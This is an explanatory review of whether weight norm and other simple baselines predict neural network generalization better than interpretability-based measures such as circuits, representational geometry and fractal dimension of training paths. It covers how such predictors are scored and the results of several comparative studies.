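# Weight norm and other simple baselines against interpretability measures as predictors of generalization

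## What is predicted, and what counts as a simple baseline

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the network does well on a set of examples. Two networks can fit the same training data perfectly and still differ a great deal on new data, and a network that shows no sign of an ability at one point in training may have it a few thousand steps later. Researchers have proposed many internal measures to predict such things before a test reveals them. These measures are numbers computed from a network's weights, its activations (the values its units take on a given input) or its path through training. Many come from interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they produce their outputs.

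Measures that take much less computation sometimes predict generalization better than complex ones. In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) trained five-layer networks on Californian housing data, using 36 combinations of training settings and ten random seeds. They then calculated the fractal dimension of the path each network's weights traced over 5,000 further training steps, which measures how intricate the path is. They compared this with how much worse each network did on new data than on its training data. The rank correlation was 0.71 for one version of fractal dimension and 0.78 for another, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the norm of the final weights, which can be computed without any topology, it was 0.92.

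### What researchers try to predict

The difference in that example is the generalization gap, which is performance on the training data minus performance on new data from the same source. A network that classifies 98% of its training images correctly and 90% of new ones has a gap of eight percentage points. In the largest early comparison of predictors, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and tested how well over 40 candidate measures predicted this gap.

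Other work predicts test accuracy itself, which is easy to confuse with the generalization gap. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) studied tiny image classifiers that were about as accurate on new images as on their training images, so there was hardly any gap to predict. The classifiers' accuracy still ranged from chance level to 56% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A measure's success at ranking these networks by accuracy is therefore not evidence that it predicts the gap.

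A different target is when an ability appears during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) that differed only in their random seed. Each one abruptly learned induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the previous time. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and Howe aimed to predict the step for each run in advance.

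Another thing to predict is a model's out-of-distribution behaviour, which is what it does on inputs of a kind its training data did not contain. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested properly, or did neither, so counting the brackets and checking the nesting gave the same answers. The two rules give different answers on a string such as ")(", which has equal counts but does not nest properly. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but they disagreed with one another on strings like ")(".

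A similar question is how much of its old ability a model will lose during fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, predicted this forgetting from how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original model's. They measured that distance with the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, which can be computed here without looking inside the network.

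### Weight norm and the other simple baselines

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights:

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The weight norm here is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a network with weights 1 and −2 in its first layer and 2 and 4 in its second, it is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, which is 9 for the same network.

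Papers use "weight norm" for different quantities. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, plot the sum of squared weights, which would be 25 here. This always ranks networks in the same order as the norm, so the difference is harmless. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, adds up the norms of the network's individual blocks of weights, which gives about 6.7 if each layer is one block. This sum can rank two networks differently from the norm of all the weights together, so results with one don't necessarily carry over to the other.

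The norm also has an obvious weakness, which is that it can change when the network's outputs don't. Suppose the four-weight network has one input, two hidden units and one output, and each hidden unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the first layer's weights by ten and dividing the second layer's by ten leaves every output the same but raises the norm from 5 to about 22. This is a functionally preserving change, meaning one that alters the weights but leaves the outputs the same or nearly the same.

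A simple baseline is any predictor that needs no analysis of what the network computes. Weight norm and the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) are two examples. Others are settings that the experimenter chooses before training: the learning rate (how large a step each update takes), the batch size (how many examples go into one update), the depth (how many layers the network has) and the parameter count. Tan and colleagues say that the ratio of learning rate to batch size is an input to the experiment, not a measure of generalization. They include it anyway, because if this ratio alone predicts which networks generalize better, a more complex measure may only be reflecting the ratio.

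Unterthiner and colleagues used a slightly more detailed baseline. For each of a network's four layers, they recorded the mean, variance and five percentiles of the connection weights, and the same seven statistics for the biases (the constants a layer adds). This gives 56 numbers per network, computed without using any images.

### Grokking, weight decay and circuits

Much of this literature studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. Nanda and colleagues reproduced it by training one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Across five seeds, training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until roughly the 10,000th pass through the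 data and then climbed to nearly 100%.

Grokking is convenient for testing predictors of generalization because the model has nothing left to improve on the training set for thousands of steps, so the training curve provides little information. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that grokking experiments differ from language-model training in dataset size, weight decay and number of passes over the data, and that no study has shown that the experiments' quantitative conclusions carry over directly.

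Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues, it shrank each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that received no other updates would lose about 63% of its size in a thousand steps. Weights stay large only if the updates from the training data keep increasing them. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (any method that discourages needlessly complicated solutions). The weight norm is a natural candidate for predicting grokking because weight decay acts on it directly.

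The other candidate predictor is the circuit, a subset of a network's components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a transformer, these components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the layers that transform information at each position. The induction ability in Howe's models depends on a circuit of two heads. The first head records, at each word, which word came before it. The second uses those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. Nanda and colleagues identified a circuit for modular addition that turns the numbers into rotations around a circle.

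### The families of internal measure

**Circuit-based** measures track how much of an already understood mechanism has formed. Nanda and colleagues, for example, remove everything from the network's outputs except the addition circuit's contribution and record the resulting loss. A measure like this is a progress measure when it changes gradually while test accuracy is still flat. Finding the circuit took a lot of manual work, and the measure applies only to that task.

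**Representational** measures describe how a network arranges examples in the space of its activations. Golwala's ratio divides the average squared distance between the centres of different classes by the average squared distance of examples from their own class's centre. It rises as the classes move further apart. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) treat each class as a cloud of points and measure, among other things, how many dimensions the cloud effectively fills.

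**Topological** measures describe how points connect. In the housing example, each point is one of the successive settings of the weights. The computation of the fractal dimension joins points within some distance of each other, increases the distance, and records when separate clusters merge.

**Spectral** measures use the singular values of a weight matrix, or related quantities. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. Spectral entropy is high when the stretching is spread evenly and low when a few directions dominate.

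The line between internal measures and simple baselines is a little blurry. Spectral entropy is computed from the weights alone, much like the 56 layer statistics, and Golwala's ratio takes little compute. Roughly, the internal measures differ from the baselines in being based on a theory of what the network is doing.

### How to score a prediction

Most comparisons use rank correlation, which asks only whether two orderings agree. It runs from −1 (one order is the reverse of the other) to 1. Take four networks:

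| Network | Weight norm | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 points |
| B | 6 | 4 points |
| C | 8 | 3 points |
| D | 9 | 7 points |

In five of the six pairs, the network with the larger norm also has the larger gap; the exception is B and C. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho is based on differences in rank position and gives 0.8 for the same table, so a tau and a rho are not directly comparable.

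A measure can achieve a high rank correlation with generalization just by tracking network depth. Jiang and colleagues consider a hypothetical measure that ranks networks by depth and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. It would score a tau of 0.362 on their image classifiers. To correct for this, they use a granulated version of tau, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages over the settings. The depth-based measure would score only 0.11 on this version.

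Partial correlation is an arithmetic way to handle the same problem. To remove the influence of parameter count, for example, one predicts both the measure and the outcome from parameter count, then correlates the residuals. If the original correlation came entirely from parameter count, the result is close to zero. Removing a variable's influence can also make the correlation stronger. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers 52 pretrained models and reports a correlation of −0.65 between accuracy and how strongly a model compresses its representations. With the influence of model size removed, the correlation was −0.71.

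R-squared applies when the prediction is a number rather than a ranking. It compares the prediction's squared errors with those of the best constant guess. A value of 0 means the prediction is no better than the constant, and 1 means it has no error. Predictions of test accuracy from the 56 layer statistics had an R-squared of 0.984 on networks not used to fit the predictor. Shenfeld and colleagues predicted forgetting from the shift in outputs, with an R-squared of 0.96 in a small image network and 0.71 in language models.

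Forecasts of when something will happen need two more numbers. Lead time is the number of training steps between the warning and the event. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the event in which the warning still fires. Howe's results show why a correlation is not enough. Across the 30 runs, the timing of the jump had a rank correlation (rho) of 0.977 with the formation of the first head in the induction circuit, and the same correlation with the training loss crossing a threshold. But the median lead time was 975 steps for the head and only 50 for the loss, which crossed its threshold when the jump was practically under way.

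Lead time on its own is just as easy to inflate, since an alarm that goes off at step one of every run has the longest possible lead. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) therefore calls for reporting lead time together with the false-alarm rate, because a lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Measuring that rate requires runs in which the event never occurs. Howe set up 15 such runs, ten with no repetition in the data and five with too few layers for the circuit to exist. The head-based alarm did not fire in any of them.

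### Predicting, causing and explaining

A measure *predicts* an outcome if knowing the measure improves one's guess about that outcome in untested networks. How varied those networks must be depends on the standard one sets. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) requires an association that holds across a range of environments, and finds that each of 24 measures has at least one environment in which it always predicts the wrong direction. The direction also changed for weight norm in experiments by Tan and colleagues, where a larger norm went with a larger gap on the housing data but a smaller gap on image classification.

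A measure *causes* an outcome if changing the measure, with everything else held fixed, would change the outcome. Jiang and colleagues describe two situations that produce the same correlation. A training setting may lower the measure, which then shrinks the generalization gap, or the setting may lower both without either affecting the other. Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention or a careful statistical control. Li and colleagues found attention patterns that went along with the nesting rule across their models, but for one type of head, removing the pattern made the models follow the rule *more*.

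An *explanation* describes how the network arrives at the outcome, and it has to be right about the steps in between. The addition circuit is a strong example, since performance collapsed when Nanda and colleagues removed parts of it. Yet they also write that they have no general way to predict when test accuracy will jump. Chou and colleagues accept prediction without explanation, and compare their measures to cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body handles fats.

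## Why the size of the weights says something about generalization

There are two reasons to expect a link between the weight norm and generalization. First, a network with small weights can fit fewer arbitrary labelings of its training data, so a good fit is better evidence that it has learned a real pattern. Second, the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and length of training all affect both the final norm and generalization, so the norm could be a good predictor even if the size of the weights had no effect on generalization.

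### Capacity bounds and the normalized margin

The capacity of a class of models is roughly the largest number of examples it can fit when the labels are random. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) uses capacity as a yardstick because it is also roughly the number of examples a model needs before its training error is a good guide to its test error. If a model could have fit any labels at all, fitting the true ones is little evidence that it will do well on new data.

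Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, so parameter count, the obvious estimate of capacity, doesn't explain why they generalize. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers could fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly even with random labels. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a forum post on the history of the field, explains that the same architecture and training method could produce a network that generalized or one that had only memorized, so nothing about the architecture or the method alone could account for the difference. Some property of the trained weights might still account for it.

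Norm-based bounds start from a limit on how much a network can increase the distance between two inputs. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which can increase the distance by at most a factor of the matrix's norm. The ReLU step between layers, which replaces negative values with zero, never increases it, so the whole network can increase the distance by at most the product of the layer norms. If that product is small, similar images must get similar outputs, and the network can't confidently assign them arbitrary labels.

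The product means little without the scale of the outputs. A classifier picks the class with the largest output, so in a network without biases, dividing all the weights by ten changes none of its decisions but makes every layer norm ten times smaller. The bounds correct for this using the margin, which is the output for the correct class minus the largest output for any other class. Dividing it by the layer norms gives the normalized margin:

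normalized margin = γ(x) / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × ‖x‖)

Here γ(x) is the margin on example x, ‖W₁‖ to ‖W_L‖ are the norms of the L layers, and ‖x‖ is the size of the input. Doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies both the margin and the product of the norms by eight, so the normalized margin doesn't change. Without normalization, scaling up the weights would be enough to improve the bound, which is why *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls normalization critical.

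The best-known bound of this kind comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a small term for bad luck in sampling, it is:

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + ‖X‖R / (γn)

Here n is the number of training examples and ‖X‖ is the norm of all the training inputs together. R is the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer's matrix can stretch an input), multiplied by a correction factor that depends on how the weights are spread within each layer. A larger γ makes the second term smaller but leaves more training examples below the threshold.

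The proof replaces the infinitely many possible networks with a finite list, built layer by layer so that every network is close to one on the list. Each later layer can multiply an approximation error by at most its spectral norm, which is why the bound contains the product of the spectral norms. The length of the list then limits how well such networks can fit random labels.

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and again with random ones. The two networks had similar margins, but after normalization the margins were clearly larger with true labels. The product of spectral norms closely followed the generalization gap during training, while the L2 norm of the weights did not. Neyshabur and colleagues found a similar pattern in VGG, another image classifier, when they divided four norms by the margin. All four results were higher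 for networks trained on random labels.

Random labels are an extreme comparison, though, and the bounds are too loose to predict a network's error. Jiang and colleagues describe almost all of them as vacuous on current tasks, meaning that they allow so much error that they rule nothing out. Researchers mostly use the quantities in the bounds to rank networks.

A newer result links the norm to simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. Suppose such a network has to compute a particular function, and let K be the length of the shortest program that computes it. As K grows, the smallest possible sum of squared weights, in units of the precision squared, approaches K / log₂K. This is a reason to prefer small norms if simple functions generalize better. But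 the result concerns the smallest norm a network computing the function could have, and training may end far from that minimum.

### Training settings and the final norm

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which falls as a network becomes more confident in correct answers. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs is enough to lower the loss further. Without weight decay, the weights therefore keep growing as long as training continues. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the final norm mostly reflects how far the optimization got, and that comparing raw norms between optimization methods is meaningless.

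The other training settings are themselves good predictors of generalization. Jiang and colleagues tested standard practical advice about each setting, such as that a higher learning rate gives a smaller generalization gap, on networks that differed only in that setting. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.733 for learning rate, 0.735 for weight decay and 0.652 for batch size. All three settings also affect the weights, so a norm that predicts the gap may only reflect one of them.

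Jiang and colleagues also had to control for training length. When they gave every network the same number of training steps, some fit the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could then predict generalization very well. They therefore trained each network until its loss reached about 0.01.

The success of weight decay doesn't settle whether weight norm predicts generalization. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a good regularizer from a good explanatory measure. Penalizing large weights may help a particular network generalize, even if the norm is a poor way to rank many trained networks.

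### The same function with different norms

Since rescaling can change the norm and leave the outputs alone, as in the four-weight network earlier, the raw norm can't be a general law of generalization. The simplest case has one weight in each of two layers:

y = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)

With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the output is 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The norm is √(4 + 9), or about 3.6. With w₁ = 20 and w₂ = 0.3, the output is the same for every x, but the norm is √(400 + 0.09), or about 20.0. The two networks are equally accurate on any data, so a rule that predicts different accuracies from their norms must be wrong about at least one of them.

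The product of the layer norms is 6 in both cases, so the normalized margin doesn't have this problem here. In wider networks, rescaling the weights around a single hidden unit may change that product, but it doesn't change the path norm. To compute the path norm, one multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output, squares these products, adds them up and takes the square root.

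One likely reason the raw norm sometimes works is that training doesn't pick at random among networks that compute the same function. Of all the positive weight pairs that multiply to 6, the pair with the smallest norm is w₁ = w₂ ≈ 2.45, with a norm of about 3.5, and weight decay pushes the weights towards it. If every network in a comparison is close to its smallest possible norm, differences in the norm partly reflect differences in the function. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that the raw norm can be an effective measure for networks trained with weight decay and stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard method of updating weights from small batches of examples).

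Normalization layers make the norm harder to interpret. They shift and rescale the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by ten doesn't change the network's outputs.

The size of those weights still affects training. When they are ten times larger, the gradient (which sets the direction and size of each update) is ten times smaller. Each update is then a hundred times smaller relative to the weights, so a larger norm works like a lower learning rate.

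Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, use this property to make the norm as large as they like. They prove that two ways of training such a network give exactly the same function at every step. One uses a fixed learning rate and weight decay. The other uses an exponentially rising learning rate and a matching schedule of weight decay, which makes its weights grow by a constant factor per step relative to the first network's. If that factor were 1.001, they would be about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 steps. They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a network that normalizes every hidden layer. The path norm and several related measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while test error stayed close to 10%.

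Jiang and colleagues dealt with the problem by folding each normalization layer's rescaling into the preceding weights before computing their measures. Norms computed with and without this step aren't comparable.

### How norms did against sharpness and gradient noise

Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven training settings and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, which makes 2,187 networks. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on a second dataset, of house numbers. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, where a positive tau means that a higher value of the measure goes with a larger generalization gap:

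| Measure | Tau | Granulated tau |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |

Sharpness is how easily small changes to the weights make the network worse on its training data. The version in the table scales each change to the size of the weight being changed. Gradient noise is how much the gradient varies between batches of examples.

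The weight norm was almost useless as a predictor here. The spectral-norm bound, similar to the one from Bartlett and colleagues, was strongly misleading, since networks with higher values of the bound tended to have smaller generalization gaps. Scaled sharpness did best. For comparison, when Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random errors of about two percentage points, the granulated tau was 0.487, slightly lower than for sharpness.

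The weight norm's relationship to the generalization gap depended on which setting varied, so a study that varied only depth and one that varied only dropout would have reached opposite conclusions. A larger norm went with a larger gap among networks that differed only in depth (0.330), as the theory predicts, but with a smaller gap among those that differed only in dropout (−0.516). Dropout switches off random units during training, and more of it usually reduces the gap but also seems to increase the norm. The path norm, final gradient noise and scaled sharpness had the expected sign for all seven settings.

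A measure whose correlation with generalization has the wrong sign can still be informative. On a test that ignores the direction of the correlation, the spectral-norm bound was the most informative of the norm-based measures, mostly because it tracked depth. These results come from fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets, and Jiang and colleagues caution that such models don't reflect those used in production.

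Cheng and colleagues think part of the problem was how earlier work combined measures. Jiang and colleagues had merged sharpness and the weight norm into single formulas, with granulated taus of 0.360 and 0.398. Cheng and colleagues keep sharpness and complexity separate. They look at pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and count how often that network has the larger generalization gap. With suitable definitions, sharpness and complexity together explained generalization well in a broad range of settings, though not all. The results were most robust when complexity was measured by the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which doesn't depend on how the weights produce those outputs.

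### Controlling the normalized margin directly

In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) set the normalized margin directly to test whether it affects generalization. They scaled all inputs to the same size and rescaled each layer to a fixed norm after every update. They also used a loss that reaches zero only when the network has a chosen margin on each training example. Because the input size and layer norms were fixed, choosing the margin determined the normalized margin.

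In some experiments, a larger normalized margin didn't lead to higher test accuracy. Networks first trained on 1,000 MNIST images without fixed norms showed the usual pattern. The one trained on true labels had larger normalized margins and 81% test accuracy, compared with 8.3% for the one trained on random labels. A second experiment fixed the norms and set the target margin for random labels 100 times higher than for true labels. This reversed the order of the margins, but the network trained on random labels still had only 10% test accuracy, which is chance level for ten digits.

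They also trained pairs of networks to have similar normalized margins on the same 500 correctly labeled images. One network in the pair had to fit a further 1,000 images with random labels. Its test accuracy was 35%, compared with 81% for the other network.

The results were different with more ordinary training. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 images in three experiments, varying the size of the starting weights, the target margin, or the normalized margin itself. Accuracy tended to rise with the normalized margin in all three, and the curves of accuracy against normalized margin nearly coincided. This is good evidence of a causal effect in this setting, since they changed the normalized margin directly.

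They explain both sets of results with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that approximates a very wide network. In this model, the output on a new example is a signal proportional to the margin plus random noise, so a larger normalized margin makes the signal stand out more. Averaging many networks with small margins should also reduce the noise, and they found that it raised accuracy to the level of a single network with a large margin. But the model describes typical functions that fit the data, and a training procedure designed to produce networks that generalize poorly, such as adding randomly labeled images to the training set, can still find an atypical one.

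### Small training changes that reverse a measure

Zhang and Louis argue that many generalization measures are fragile, meaning that small changes to ordinary training can alter a measure's size or reverse its trend while hardly affecting test error.

The path norm did fairly well in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. In a separate experiment, ResNet-50, a common image classifier, was trained on increasing amounts of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With the SGD optimizer and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimizer and the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and changed direction along the way. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.001, it started above 100,000 and fell by a factor of about 10,000. The test error was similar in all three cases.

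The path norm was just as unreliable as a sign of how hard the data were. As Zhang and Louis corrupted more of the training labels, it fell with an SGD learning rate of 0.001 but rose with a rate of 0.1. How other measures changed during training depended on the optimizer. After ResNet-50 had reached 100% training accuracy, its weight norm and the distance from its starting weights kept rising with Adam but stayed level with SGD. Measured with spectral norms, that distance rose with Adam and fell with SGD.

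To compare measures, they trained three architectures on two image datasets, with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. They then took pairs of networks with test errors within one percentage point of each other and calculated how much each measure typically differed. Converted from logarithms to ratios, the results include:

| Measure | Typical ratio between equally accurate networks |
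|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1.0 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise scaled to each weight | 1.1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes, original | 1.7 |
| Weight norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

The PAC-Bayes measures are based on how much random noise a network's weights can tolerate. The product of spectral norms varies widely because small differences multiply across dozens of layers. The weight norm varied mainly with the training settings and much less with the random seed.

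Stability isn't enough to make a measure useful. The parameter count is stable because it doesn't depend on training. The original PAC-Bayes measure is less sensitive to training settings than the path norm, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder.

The measure that held up best is a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. It ranked the three datasets correctly, rose as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels, and followed the improvement in test error as they added data. When they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, which makes no difference to a fully connected network, the bound stayed at 0.142. When they shuffled the training and test images differently, which makes the task practically impossible, it rose to 0.532. However, the bound depends only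 on the architecture and the data, so it stays the same when the optimizer changes and can't explain why one optimizer generalizes better than another.

Optimizers affect what a network learns, so one could object that a good measure should respond to them. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the network's predictions change, but they criticize measures that change a lot when the predictions and test error stay about the same. They suggest comparing networks at matched points, such as when each first reaches 100% training accuracy.

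They also want anyone who proposes a measure to report how it responds to different learning rates and optimizers, whether it ranks easy and hard datasets correctly, and whether it keeps drifting after the network has fit its training data. They recommend new measures that rescaling can't change, or that are based on the function the network computes. They advise against using raw weight sizes without an explicit reason why the scale should matter.

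## Topological and representational measures against norm, learning rate and depth

The weight norm describes the weights at the end of training, while topological measures, such as the fractal dimension in the housing example, describe the path the weights took during training. The reasoning is that a network whose weights move through a simpler region has fewer chances to fit its training data by luck.

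### The fractal dimension of a training path

The measure's full name is the persistent-homology dimension. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, gave a practical way to estimate it. In the version that Tan and colleagues used, the steps are:

1. Train the network until it converges, then train for 5,000 more steps and save points along the path of the weights.
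2. Pick k of the saved points at random and connect them with a minimal spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the points with the smallest total length.
3. Repeat with larger values of k, and plot the logarithm of the tree's length against the logarithm of k.
4. Fit a straight line through the plot. If its slope is m, the dimension is 1 / (1 − m).

If the points all lie on a line segment, adding more doesn't lengthen the tree once it covers the segment, so the slope is 0 and the dimension is 1. If the points fill a square, the distance between neighbours shrinks like 1/√k while the number of links grows like k. The tree's length therefore grows like √k, which gives a slope of 1/2 and a dimension of 2. Irregular paths can have dimensions that aren't whole numbers.

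The tree's link lengths are also the distances at which separate clusters merge in persistent homology, the procedure described earlier.

### Why a low dimension should mean a small gap

Covering a set of dimension d with balls of radius r takes roughly (1/r)^d balls. If small changes to the weights barely change the loss, all the networks inside one small ball perform about equally well. A low-dimensional path through weight space therefore contains few networks that perform differently, so it's less likely that one of them does much better on the training data than on new data by chance.

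Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that almost all the bounds in this line of work have the same form. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is:

largest gap on the path ≤ √((complexity of the path + dependence on the data) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and the complexity can be the fractal dimension. The dependence term measures how strongly the path depends on which examples are in the training set. No one knows how to compute it for the optimizers people use in practice. If this term is large, a low dimension doesn't guarantee a small gap.

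Birdal and colleagues measured distance between the weights, and had to assume that the loss can't change too quickly as the weights change. In 2023 Benjamin Dupuis and colleagues removed this assumption by using a different distance, which Tan and colleagues describe as the average absolute difference between the losses of two settings of the weights on the training examples. This distance also avoids the rescaling problem that affects norms, since two networks with the same outputs are at distance zero.

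The early evidence was encouraging but limited. For AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes), Birdal and colleagues found a tau between dimension and generalization gap of 0.933, 0.357 and 0.733 at three batch sizes. They varied the learning rate within each batch size, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily with the learning rate might have correlated with the gap equally well. They also added the dimension as a penalty to the loss of a small image classifier, which raised test accuracy, mostly at learning rates where the network otherwise trained badly.

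### The comparison with weight norm and learning rate

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiments of Dupuis and colleagues and added two baselines: the norm of the final weights and the ratio of learning rate to batch size. They used six learning rates and six batch sizes, with plain SGD and no weight decay. There were five pairs of model and dataset, with ten seeds each except for AlexNet, which had one. These are the rank correlations (rho) with the generalization gap:

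| Model and data | Dimension, weight distance | Dimension, loss distance | Weight norm | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, housing | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

The norm has a stronger correlation than either dimension in every row, ignoring the sign. But the sign of its correlation changes between the housing and image data, so someone using the norm to choose between networks would need to know the sign in advance. The dimensions have the advantage that their correlations have the sign the theory predicts in nine cases out of ten.

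On the image data, the norm also adds little to what the experimenter already knew, because the ratio of learning rate to batch size does at least as well in all three rows. For AlexNet, both have a correlation of −0.98 with the gap, which is only possible if their correlation with each other is above 0.9. The norm's success on the image data may therefore just reflect the training settings. This can't explain its success on the housing data, where the ratio is a poor predictor.

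The norm's lead also depends on the statistic. For the seven-layer network on MNIST, the two dimensions had granulated tau values of 0.88 and 0.90, while the norm had −0.83 and the ratio −0.91.

The one negative result for a dimension, −0.31 for AlexNet, comes from several runs with high learning rates, which had very high loss-based dimensions but small gaps. Tan and colleagues couldn't explain why these runs appeared in their experiments and not in earlier ones. Measurement noise may be part of the problem. When they trained AlexNet for longer and estimated the loss-based dimension again from steps 10,000 to 15,000 after convergence, the new estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with those from the first 5,000 steps. The estimates based on weight distance were more stable, with a correlation of 0.92.

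### Controlling for the learning rate

The learning rate affects how far the weights move at each step, so it directly affects the shape of the path. To check whether it accounts for the results, Tan and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between dimension and gap at each batch size, controlling for the learning rate.

For the dimension based on weight distance, most of the correlation disappeared. On the housing data, 8 of the 12 partial correlations were not significantly different from zero. On MNIST, the correlation persisted mainly at small batch sizes. For example, it was 0.81 for the seven-layer network at a batch size of 32.

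Tan and colleagues suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure, because the learning rate explained away fewer of its correlations. This is true on MNIST, where all six partial correlations for the seven-layer network were positive and significant. On the housing data, the overall correlations were 0.78 and 0.67, but 7 of the 12 partial correlations were significantly negative, with values as low as −0.82. Among housing networks with the same batch size, a higher dimension usually went with a smaller gap after allowing for the learning rate, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

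They also ran a conditional-independence test to check whether the dimension carries any information about the gap once the learning rate is known. It compares the observed relationship with what remains after shuffling values among runs with the same batch size and learning rate. On MNIST, 20 of the 24 tests found no evidence of a relationship, while on the housing data 20 of the 24 did find one. But the test detects relationships in either direction, and the partial correlations were negative, so the housing result doesn't support the theory either.

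For the seven-layer network on MNIST, the loss-based dimension had a significant partial correlation at all six batch sizes, but the independence test detected a relationship at only two. One likely reason is that the partial correlation removes only the linear effect of the learning rate on the rankings, while the independence test uses shuffling to compare runs that differ only in their random seed.

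Tan and colleagues didn't run these checks on the weight norm, so its higher correlations could be due to the learning rate as much as the dimensions' correlations are.

### Poor starting points and wider networks

A stricter test is to create networks that are known to generalize badly. Tan and colleagues trained networks to memorize random labels, then trained them on the true labels, starting from the resulting weights. The final networks fit the true labels but had larger generalization gaps than networks with ordinary starting weights.

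The dimensions should have been higher for these networks, and they were for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. But for a five-layer network on MNIST and another convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both dimensions were lower, so they ranked the worse networks as better. These experiments used 20 or 30 seeds. Tan and colleagues found no pattern in when the dimensions fail.

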